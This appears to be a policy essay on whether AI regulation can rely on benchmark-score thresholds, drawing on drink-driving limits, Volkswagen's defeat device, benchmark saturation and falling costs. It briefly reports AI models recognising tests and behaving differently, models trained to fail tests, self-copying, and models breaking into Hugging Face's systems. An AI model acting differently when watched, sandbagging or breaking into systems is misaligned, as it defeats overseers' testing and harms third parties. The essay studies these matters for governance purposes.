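A developer can measure how often its model recognises a test, but that rate is not enough to correct a score. Anthropic's safety document for Mythos 5.2 links the model's awareness of being tested to some concrete choice it made in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the document gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A regulator would need to know both the size and the direction of the effect to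 judge how far to trust the result.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Regulators have already dealt with a product that detected its own test. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. According to a September 2015 notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software did this using the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

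Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Repeating the official test would never have exposed them. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and it admitted to the software only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

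American rules already prohibited such software, known as a defeat device. With a few exceptions, the term covers anything that makes the emission controls less effective in normal driving, even if it was built for some other purpose. But regulators lacked a test that could find one. Within days of the notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it would also test cars under other conditions that might occur in normal use, and it declined to describe those tests in advance. The European Union, which had been preparing road tests before the scandal, required them for new types of car from September 2017. It later gave the European Commission the power to check cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

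A definition based on effect would suit AI even better than cars, because a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately. A law that required proof of intent would not cover such a model. The law could instead forbid a company from relying on a test result when the model behaves materially worse in ordinary use.

The road test is harder to copy. AISI's exercise was realistic because it used the real internet, which is how Mythos 5 reached a real maintainer. A road test of a dirty car adds a little pollution to the air, but a fully realistic test of a dangerous model could cause the harm the law is meant to prevent. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Regulators can try to make simulations more convincing and compare the results with records of what the model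 does after release. But for rare and catastrophic misuse, ordinary records will probably contain nothing to compare.

### Scores that rise without cheating

A threshold can also lose its meaning when everyone is honest. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and solved the last problem no AI had solved, as the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026).

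| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | 2 |

The test changed too. In November 2025 Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text on each problem, because more and more models were reaching the old limit. In June 2026 it released a second version that addressed errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven.

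Models became much better at these problems, and those corrections explain little of the rise. Epoch AI left 31 of the original problems unchanged, so a model that could solve all of those would have scored at least about 62 percent on the first version. The bigger text allowance can't explain the later increases either, because it was already in place when GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31 percent.

Forecasts would have been a poor guide for setting a legal limit on this benchmark. According to QbitAI, Epoch AI once suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. If a legislator had set a limit of 50 percent in 2025, intending it as an alarm for the distant future, several companies would have passed it about a year later.

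Once models reach the top of a scale, the test can no longer tell them apart. GPT-6 Astra's score is equivalent to 40 correct answers on the 41 unpublished problems in the new version, so a far more capable model could gain only one more. To set a higher limit, the regulator would need a harder benchmark and would have to run the same models on both tests to compare the two scales. One successor, FrontierMath Erdős, requires complete, computer-checked proofs of open problems, and Astra solved 2 of its 68.

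A law also has to define when a test is saturated, and there are at least two reasonable definitions. Epoch AI called Tier 4 saturated because AI had solved every problem at least once. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose calling a test saturated only when the three best models all score within one percentage point of the maximum. One wrong answer out of 41 lowers a score by 2.4 percentage points, so by their rule Tier 4 was still usable in September 2026.

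### The same score for less money

Even if the best models stopped improving, more and more people could afford a model that achieves a given score. Roodman (2026) reports in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA-diamond for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the decline at about 725-fold. At those prices, running all 198 questions would have cost about $59 with o3 and 8 cents with Luna.

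The rate varies by benchmark, from about threefold a year on one set of competition mathematics problems to more than twentyfold on another, according to earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025). Even the lowest of these rates is fast compared with the pace of legislation.

A model can also become more dangerous at the same score if it gets cheaper to run. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a harmful task on each independent try, and an attacker can afford one try. If the cost falls 13-fold, the attacker can afford 13 tries, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 49 percent, although the model's score on a single try hasn't changed. This calculation applies only where one success is enough and the attacker can fail repeatedly without getting caught.

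Meanwhile, models that no company controls reach the same score. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several measures. A regulator may need to deal with only a few large developers to enforce a limit in the first year, but after that it may have to enforce the limit against anyone with a good home computer.

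### A fixed line or a moving one

A blood-alcohol level of 0.08 percent affects people in much the same way now as it did in the 1960s, so a legislature can keep the same limit for decades. A fixed benchmark score lacks this stability, and whether to change it depends on the purpose of the limit.

If the threshold marks a dangerous level of ability, it should stay where it is as models improve, and the law should cover more of them every year. Lawmakers might lower it if a weaker model became dangerous because people could cheaply run it many times. If the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, as in the European formula, it has to rise as they improve.

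The six-monthly updates in the European proposal suit the pace of the technology, but they weaken the main advantage of a rule, which is that people know what it requires before they act. A company planning a large model may not know which test or cut-off will apply when the model is finished.

Raising the cut-off would rarely hurt a company that had prepared for the old one, but changing the test is riskier. When Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with, an unchanged model could score higher. If a legal test changed in the same way, a model that a company lawfully released in October could be over the limit in November.

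The regulator could announce changes well in advance and run a few older models on both versions, as Epoch AI did after increasing the text allowance. It could also apply a new test only to models released afterwards. But older models would then stay under the weaker test just as they became cheap enough for almost anyone to use.

Brundage and colleagues would tie the timing to events instead of the calendar. An audit finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stopped being true. For example, a finding that a model is under the limit might assume that users can't get much better results with their own software, and would lapse if somebody published software that tripled the score. A company still couldn't predict when a finding would lapse, but it would know which discoveries could cause that, and it wouldn't be retested every six months when nothing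 relevant had changed.

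## Should crossing a score trigger the consequence automatically?

Under a per se breath-alcohol limit, prosecutors who prove the reading don't need to prove that the driver was impaired. The equivalent for AI would be a law that delayed or banned the release of any model scoring above, say, 60 percent on a virology test, whatever else the company knew about the model. Even people who want firm limits on AI disagree about whether a score alone should be enough to block a release.

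### Fixing the answer in advance

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns by AI companies were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions. Adler was talking about the speed of AI development, but predictability and verifiability also support automatic limits on benchmark scores. A company that knows the limit can prepare its safeguards before reaching it. Outsiders can check whether the company has crossed the limit by comparing it with the score, as critics did when Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's limit on dishonesty.

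An automatic threshold is also harder to negotiate away. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the race for customers and investors a recipe for the worst outcomes and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A company that decides case by case is under the most commercial pressure when it has finished an expensive model and a rival is about to release one. Lawmakers who set the threshold two years earlier would have decided before any particular product depended on it.

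A shared limit also helps companies that want to be careful. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company may prefer that everyone slows down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground. If the same limit binds them all, a company loses less ground by obeying it.

These advantages depend on somebody other than the company setting the limit. xAI set its own numerical limits and dropped them all within sixteen months. A developer also can't predict a score as easily as a driver, who can count drinks before getting into the car. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, points out that a developer can reliably find out what a model can do only after paying to train it.

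### Judging all the evidence

Microsoft takes the opposite view in its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, defending thresholds written in words as more flexible while the science of assessing these models is still young. Amazon's trial of its unreleased model illustrates the value of that flexibility, since a limit on the quality of the model's instructions would have missed the difference in uplift between chemical and radiological weapons.

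A score also leaves out what the company does with the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them. (Amodei uses the point to argue for legislation, not against it.)

California Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models above a certain training cost and amount of compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes Newsom asking whether the state should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

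It is hard to find a suitable evaluator. Under most company frameworks the company judges its own model, and outsiders can rarely show that it judged wrongly, because it can reply that it weighed the evidence differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. A regulator would have less reason to be lenient, but it would need enough staff and evidence to examine every model, including many harmless ones.

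### Letting the number start an inquiry

Regulators can avoid most of that work by using a number to choose which models to examine. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use compute only for this purpose. They note that easily measured quantities make it clear whom the law covers, while quantities closer to the risk identify the right models, and that a regulator can seldom have both. They therefore propose that the more roughly a measure tracks risk, the less burdensome and final the consequence should be.

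Heim and Koessler consider compute a very crude proxy for risk. It predicts a model's errors in training, which predict its abilities, which in turn predict its risk, and none of these links is perfect. They therefore argue that passing a compute threshold should trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the results should decide which safeguards the model needs. They would also let the threshold trigger a few precautions immediately, such as stronger cybersecurity, provided the company can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

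The Institute for Law and AI article similarly treats a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls such thresholds imprecise but useful for preselecting models. Bommasani and colleagues give examples of what a threshold might trigger, including disclosure, outside assessment and the reporting of harmful incidents, none of which stops a release.

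Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to trigger an assessment, not to establish that anyone has done harm. Heim and Koessler give the example of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires an online platform to assess its systemic risks once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a thorough assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

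### Hooker's objection to compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who led the nonprofit research division of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds in July 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?*, Hooker found "no clear scientific support" for using them as a proxy for risk, and called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) restates one of the reasons, which is that a model can become more capable, and so riskier, without any increase in its training compute if its users let it reason for longer, take the best of many attempts or look things up.

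Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told SecurityWeek that the measure was already becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models. Jernite added that a widely used product can do a lot of harm even if it is too small to attract scrutiny.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper raises relevant problems but misjudges what the thresholds are for. If compute only selects models for testing, the developer of a harmless model above the line loses some time and money but can then show that the model is harmless. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 1047, defended the line as a clear way to exempt models already known to be unable to cause critical harm. Transformer argues that without a filter, regulators would have to demand dangerous-capability tests of every new model, which only the largest companies could afford.

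These replies are persuasive about models above the compute threshold, but not about dangerous models below it, which a compute filter misses. Transformer accepts this and suggests also covering any model whose capabilities match those of models above the threshold. That would reintroduce capability tests for models below the threshold, though perhaps only quick ones.

### Do the same arguments apply to scores?

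The table shows the different weaknesses of benchmark scores and compute. It draws mainly on Heim and Koessler and the Institute for Law and AI article.

| | Training compute | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| When does the company know it? | Approximately, before training | Only when there is a model to test |
| Can outsiders check it? | Yes, with help from the firms that supply the computers | Only with access to the model and an agreed method |
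| Can a company lower it and keep the model's ability? | Not easily, using the same training methods | Yes, by training the model to fail or testing it badly |
| Does it reflect improved training methods? | No | Yes |
| How close is it to the risk? | Further away | Closer |

Jernite's point about smaller models is much less of a problem for scores. If a developer gets the same ability from a tenth of the compute, the model drops below a compute threshold but keeps its score. Hooker's point about extra computation after training still applies, because a score reflects only the effort and software that the testers used. The complaint that fixed numbers go out of date also applies. Hooker's doubt about the link to risk applies less strongly, since a virology test at least measures something a weapon-maker would need.

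Not all of the replies to Hooker apply to benchmark scores either. A regulator can defend a score, like compute, as only a filter. But compute appeals largely because companies and regulators know it early and can check it cheaply, and Heim and Koessler reject capability evaluations as a first filter because evaluations lack these advantages. Cost has since become a smaller obstacle for simple tests. At mid-2026 prices, running GPQA-diamond on a cheap model costs a few cents, so a regulator could demand a basic benchmark from almost any developer, though the result would still arrive only after training.

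Heim and Koessler would use capability thresholds at the next stage, to decide which safeguards a model needs. They have in mind thorough evaluations, which may include experts trying for days to draw out dangerous abilities. A single benchmark score is only the quickest part of such an evaluation. If the consequence should match the quality of the proxy, a score could justify somewhat more than compute does, such as a short hold on release while testers complete the rest of the evaluation, but not a permanent ban.

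### How many cases does the rule have to decide?

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* offers another way to choose. A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to do the research before anyone acts, but it is cheaper to follow and enforce. A standard is cheap to write, and people pay for it each time they have to work out what it requires. If R is the extra cost of writing the rule, s is the saving in each case and n is the number of cases, the rule is worth writing when

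n × s > R

Drink-driving easily passes this test, because police stop large numbers of broadly similar drivers. Researchers could spend years measuring the crash risk at each alcohol level because courts would use the results so often.

There are far fewer advanced AI models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. The number grows faster each year.

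A score limit can be worth its cost even if it applies to few models, because judging an AI model costs much more than judging a driver. Suppose, with invented figures, that setting a reliable limit costs $20 million more than writing a standard and saves $500,000 of expert time per model. The limit would pay for itself after 40 models, and about 165 are forecast. But if the regulator had to repeat the research for each new version of the limit, and the 165 models were spread evenly over four versions, each version would cover about 41 models and barely break even. How quickly benchmarks go out of date is therefore as much of a problem for a rule as the small number of models.

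AI models also differ from one another more than drivers do. A general chatbot, a specialised biology model and a model that anyone can download might all score 50 percent on the same test and need quite different treatment. Legislators could write a separate rule for each kind, but each rule would apply to only a few models, and some might apply to none.

On costs alone, then, Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard for the final decision about an advanced model. It gives more support to using a number to filter which models need a full assessment. Every developer has to find out whether the law covers it, even if its models fall well short of the line, so many more developers use the filter than face a full assessment. A filter also costs less to write because it can be useful when it is only roughly right.

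### After the act or after the harm?

Kaplow's comparison doesn't account for catastrophes. Courts could work out what "under the influence" meant by judging drivers after the event, because the harm in each case was limited and each verdict guided later drivers. But a society can't learn what counts as an unacceptable biological risk by waiting for an epidemic and then deciding that a company was careless.

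The threat of being judged afterwards may not deter a company enough either. Under California's SB 53, the maximum penalty per violation is a thousandth of the damage at which an incident counts as catastrophic. Injured people could also sue, but no company could pay for a large enough disaster. Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with a passage in which Amodei writes that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but rejects the idea that liability alone can ensure safety.

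The danger of catastrophe is a strong reason to decide before release, but it doesn't require the decision to follow automatically from a score. Under a standard, the judge decides after the company has acted, but that act can be finishing a model or applying to release it. Drug regulators judge each new medicine on all the trial evidence before anyone can sell it. An AI regulator could do the same if the law forbade release until it had decided. The danger does rule out a standard that nobody applies until something has gone wrong.

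Deciding early also has drawbacks. The regulator would have to keep up with companies that release several models in a few months, and a slow review would keep useful models from people who need them. The regulator could use a score to exempt models that are clearly incapable of serious harm from a full review, though this would help only while some models still get low scores.

### How serious is the consequence?

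Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what the score would trigger. In the invented example of 1,000 models discussed earlier, a model that outscored the experts had a 17 percent chance of being dangerous. That is high enough to justify another month of testing, but far too low for a criminal conviction and probably too low for a permanent ban. Exceeding a drink-driving limit can lead automatically to a conviction because legislators decided that driving above the limit was wrong in itself, but few people would say the same about training a model that is good at virology.

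The best evidence of what specialists think comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published in Oxford in August 2025. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest AI researchers from outside it. In September and October 2024, 166 took part, though only about 115 answered the later questions. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

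They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They also agreed that compute by itself should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20).

Respondents were less sure that thresholds should be numerical. The average response was 0.62, and 32 percent neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement. The most divisive statement was that some thresholds should use training compute, followed by the statement that capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development.

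Their answers about consequences depended on what the threshold measured. In this survey, a capability threshold is based on both the model's abilities and the safeguards. A red line is an ability that no safeguard would make acceptable, and a risk threshold is a level of probability and severity of harm.

| What has happened | Response | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Model exceeds a compute threshold | Assess its risks further | 0.97 |
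| Model exceeds a capability threshold | Add safeguards | 1.23 |
| Model exceeds a capability threshold and the company can't add adequate safeguards | Pause development and release | 0.83 |
| Model crosses a red line | Pause development and release | 1.27 |
| Model exceeds a risk threshold | Examine it further before release | 1.49 |
| Model exceeds a risk threshold | Forbid release under a strict rule | 0.00 |

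The experts were exactly neutral about a strict rule for risk thresholds, mainly because they thought current methods of estimating risk were unreliable. They supported pausing at a red line, but that question assumed the model really had crossed it, so their answer doesn't imply support for an automatic consequence. They also agreed that the limitations of existing evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and assess (1.21). We can consistently believe that a company must stop if its model can copy itself without human approval, and that no benchmark score proves that the model has this ability.

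Company employees were less keen on outside scrutiny. On average they slightly disagreed with using compute to choose models for further examination (−0.17), while everyone else agreed (0.79). The company figure may come from only a dozen people, because every company average that Schuett and colleagues publish for this comparison is a multiple of one-twelfth.

The survey is also more than two years old, and it had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea. Schuett and colleagues warn that it may have implied they were. The survey is decent evidence that informed people wanted thresholds to lead to reporting and further checks, but it gives little support to using a score to decide whether a model is released.

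### A delay that no rule required

Anthropic recently used its judgement to delay pretraining its next model, the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It wanted to make the model's behaviour match its developers' intentions more closely and to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Amodei said no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

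Because the new model did not exist yet and could not be tested, a score limit could have caused this delay only by applying to the previous model. Suppose a law forbade any company whose best model scored above a certain level from starting a larger training run until the company's security met a stated standard. If Anthropic's existing model scored above that level, the company would have had to wait until it met the standard, whether that took two weeks or six months. Every competitor with a model above that level would have had to meet the same standard. If Anthropic's model scored just below the level, the law would have required nothing, though Anthropic could still have chosen to wait.

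A score would have been an odd trigger, though, because Anthropic's stated concerns were its security and the quality of its alignment, and a test of the old model's virology or hacking skills measures neither. Planned compute would work better, because the company could estimate it before training began. A rule triggered by accidents would have missed this case, but it would have covered OpenAI, which, according to Axios, paused its own training earlier in 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

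So Anthropic used its judgement to catch a problem that a simple numerical rule could easily have missed. But outsiders have to take most of this on trust. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would expose a fake pause. Firms that supply computing power could provide a better check, since Heim and Koessler note that they can verify how much a developer uses without seeing the model. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have access like that of employees. But without a published standard, these firms and evaluators could only confirm that the pause happened, not whether six weeks was enough.

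The delay also doesn't show that judgement will survive commercial pressure. A delay that investors disliked would be a harder test. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the news, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

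The same announcement included a rule that is much closer to automatic. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. The length of the wait is fixed, but somebody still has to decide which models advance the frontier. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its competitors had to wait too.

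## How can a threshold allow for the gap between score and hazard?

A benchmark threshold can restrict a harmless model or leave a hazardous one unrestricted. No threshold avoids both mistakes, because harmless and hazardous models can get the same score. The best threshold therefore depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

### What each mistake costs

A false alarm here means putting safeguards on a harmless model, and a miss means releasing a hazardous one without them. Call their costs C_FP and C_FN, for false positive and false negative. If the evidence gives the model a probability p of being hazardous, imposing safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and releasing the model without them has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The safeguards are worth having when

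p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which is the same as

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Criminal law treats convicting an innocent person as a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, missing a real hazard is probably worse than requiring needless safeguards. If it is fifty times as bad, a regulator should act when the probability of hazard is above 1/51, or about 2 percent.

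A regulator that acts when a model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous will usually be restricting harmless models. In the invented example of 1,000 models, those that outscored the experts had a 17 percent chance of being dangerous, and the rest had about a 1 percent chance. If missing a dangerous model is fifty times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the regulator should put safeguards on all the high scorers, although about five in six of them are harmless.

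The fifty-to-one ratio is an assumption, and there are good reasons to dispute it. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will also block some from people working on vaccines. If that delays a treatment by a year, patients die, though nobody can identify them. The EU's code of practice for advanced models (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) encourages ways of reducing biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, warns that classifying too many models as risky could hold back innovation and burden smaller companies in particular, while classifying too few would leave serious dangers unaddressed. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add that companies can set overly restrictive thresholds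 if they consider only whether an ability could cause a disaster and not how likely that is.

The regulator doesn't need to know exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, though. For a model with a 17 percent chance of being dangerous, safeguards are worthwhile if a miss is at least 4.7 times as bad. People who think it is 10 times as bad and people who think it is 500 times as bad would both favor safeguards for that model, but someone who thinks it is 3 times as bad would not.

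The ratio also depends on what the threshold triggers, since a needless month of testing does much less harm than a needless ban. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the expected harm, the regulator should halve C_FN in the formula, which raises the 2 percent line to about 4 percent.

### Which side of the limit to act on

British police gave drivers the benefit of the doubt by prosecuting only at 40 µg or more, although the limit was 35. An AI regulator that worries more about missing a dangerous model than about flagging a safe one should set its guard band below the limit and act on scores that fall within it.

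The European formula shows how much the two approaches differ. Its example cut-off is 0.99, and GPT-4o's score has a standard error of 0.13. This example assumes that other models' scores have the same standard error, that a model is hazardous exactly when its true level is 0.99 or more, that errors follow a bell curve, and that the regulator knows nothing else about the model. A model that scores 1.16, which is 1.33 standard errors above the cut-off, then has a 91 percent chance of being hazardous. One that scores 0.72, which is 2.06 standard errors below, has a 2 percent chance.

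| How the regulator weighs the mistakes | Probability at which it acts | Score at which it acts |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm ten times as bad as a miss | 91% | 1.16 |
| Both equally bad | 50% | 0.99 |
| Miss fifty times as bad as a false alarm | 2% | 0.72 |

Mistral Large, at 0.94, would face restrictions under a guard band that favoured the public, while GPT-4o, with a higher score of 0.99, would avoid them under one that favoured developers.

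A more precise test would bring the lines closer together. Using four times as many GPQA-diamond questions would reduce the standard error to 0.08 and raise the cautious line from 0.72 to 0.83. Companies whose models score between those two values would therefore have a reason to pay for better tests. If the guard band favoured developers instead, a company whose model scored just above the limit would have a reason to prefer a less precise test, which would help it escape the limit.

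In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a threshold that resolves uncertainty in the developer's favor. Their test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if its rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of the 95 percent range is above zero. They would fix in advance the number of trials, the software and the amount of text the model may use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten trials, which gives a range of 3 to 56 percent, and Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten.

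The statistical condition adds nothing here, because a single success in any number of trials already puts the lower end of the range above zero. One success is therefore enough under the rule, which is strict, but the rule can still miss a capable model. A model that fails all ten trials could have a true success rate as high as 31 percent, and a model with a true rate of 20 percent would fail all ten about one time in nine. A regulator more worried about such misses would use the upper end of the range. It would then take 72 failures in a row to show that a model's true rate was below 5 percent.

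### Errors that no margin can absorb

A guard band works for errors whose usual size the tester knows, such as those from using few questions. It is much less useful when testers fail to draw out a model's full ability. Better software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13 to 95 percent, and a margin wide enough to allow for that would put nearly every model over the limit. The only real remedy is better testing, and the EU code requires companies to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could.

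A guard band can't correct a proxy error. In Amazon's trial, the model's chemical and radiological instructions got almost the same ratings, but only the radiological ones gave enough uplift to meet the company's criteria. Moving the threshold would restrict both or neither, so a regulator needs some other kind of evidence to tell them apart.

### Letting the developer disprove the hazard

A rebuttable presumption, like the EU's for models above its compute threshold, lets the developer present evidence that its model is not dangerous. This can correct false alarms, including those caused by a bad proxy, but it can't catch dangerous models below the threshold, because no developer will argue that its own low-scoring model is dangerous. The European Commission can partly make up for this by designating models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

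METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) applies the idea to benchmarks. It is written for an imaginary company that wants to follow the EU code. The company presumes that a model has reached the biological risk tier if it scores about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4 and two other models whose developers had taken precautions. Later evidence, such as a laboratory uplift study, can overturn the presumption. (METR doesn't endorse the example as good enough. In a later version, METR (2025) adds that it does not believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels.)

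The difficulty is deciding how strong that evidence must be. The 2025 laboratory trial found no significant uplift, but it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose a model has a 17 percent chance of being dangerous, that "dangerous" means doubling those odds, and that a trial wrongly finds uplift from a harmless model 5 percent of the time. A negative result from a trial with the same 36 percent chance of detection would lower the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 12 percent. Lowering it below 2 percent would require a trial with a better than 90 percent chance of detecting the danger. A negative result should therefore count under the law only if the trial could have found dangerous uplift, since a company could otherwise rebut the presumption by running a trial too small to find anything.

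### A cheap test, then an expensive one

Large trials are too slow and expensive to run on every model, so most proposals start with cheaper tests. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, begins with low-cost evaluations and moves to full tests of hazardous abilities only if a model crosses an early threshold.

A second test removes false alarms, but it can't catch a dangerous model that passed the first, and it may clear some that the first test caught. The table applies this to the 1,000 invented models, 100 of which are dangerous. The second test wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless models it examines. A needless restriction counts as 1 unit of loss, and the table leaves out the cost of testing.

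| Policy | Needless restrictions | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict no models | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Restrict every model | 900 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Restrict all high scorers | 450 | 5 | 500 | 700 |
| Add a second test that catches 90% of dangerous models | 45 | 14.5 | 190 | 770 |
| Add a second test that catches 98% of dangerous models | 45 | 6.9 | 114 | 390 |

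If a miss is 10 times as bad as a needless restriction, even the weaker second test is a great improvement. If a miss is 50 times as bad, that test does more harm than good, because the extra misses outweigh the 405 needless restrictions it avoids. It would have to catch at least 91.5 percent of the dangerous models it examined to be worth using. A regulator that is very worried about misses should therefore keep some safeguards on a model that passes a mediocre second test.

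### Requiring both signs of danger, or either

Vanschoren, who co-wrote the proposal behind the European formula, suggests a dual trigger in another study for the Joint Research Centre. The trigger combines general capability benchmarks with safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful output or behaves in harmful ways. Vanschoren argues that a very capable model may be harmless, while a weaker one may still be able to help with an attack and not refuse to. The study does not represent the European Commission's position.

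How a regulator combines the triggers matters as much as what they measure. Suppose each of two tests catches 90 percent of hazardous models and wrongly flags 20 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If the law restricts a model when either test flags it, the pair catches 99 percent of hazardous models and wrongly flags 36 percent of harmless ones. If the law requires both tests to flag it, the pair catches 81 percent and wrongly flags 4 percent. If a tenth of models are hazardous, and missing one is fifty times as bad as restricting a harmless model, the either-test rule is clearly better. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two benchmarks that use the same software or omit the same practical skills will misjudge the same models.

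Vanschoren's plan is somewhere in between. Every model would take a cheap capability test and some tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored low and showed no warning signs would usually skip the expensive safety tests, unless the developer intended them for a high-risk use such as medical diagnosis. A model that was weak overall but unusually good at virology could therefore go undetected. Giving every model a short virology test would address this at little cost.

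Some safety benchmarks mainly measure refusals, so a good result on one shouldn't cancel a high capability score if users can remove the model's safeguards.

### Working back from the harm

All these remedies start with what a score indicates, whereas Koessler and colleagues start with the harm. They recommend that companies and regulators first set a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm they will accept. They would then model how an AI system could lead to that harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit.

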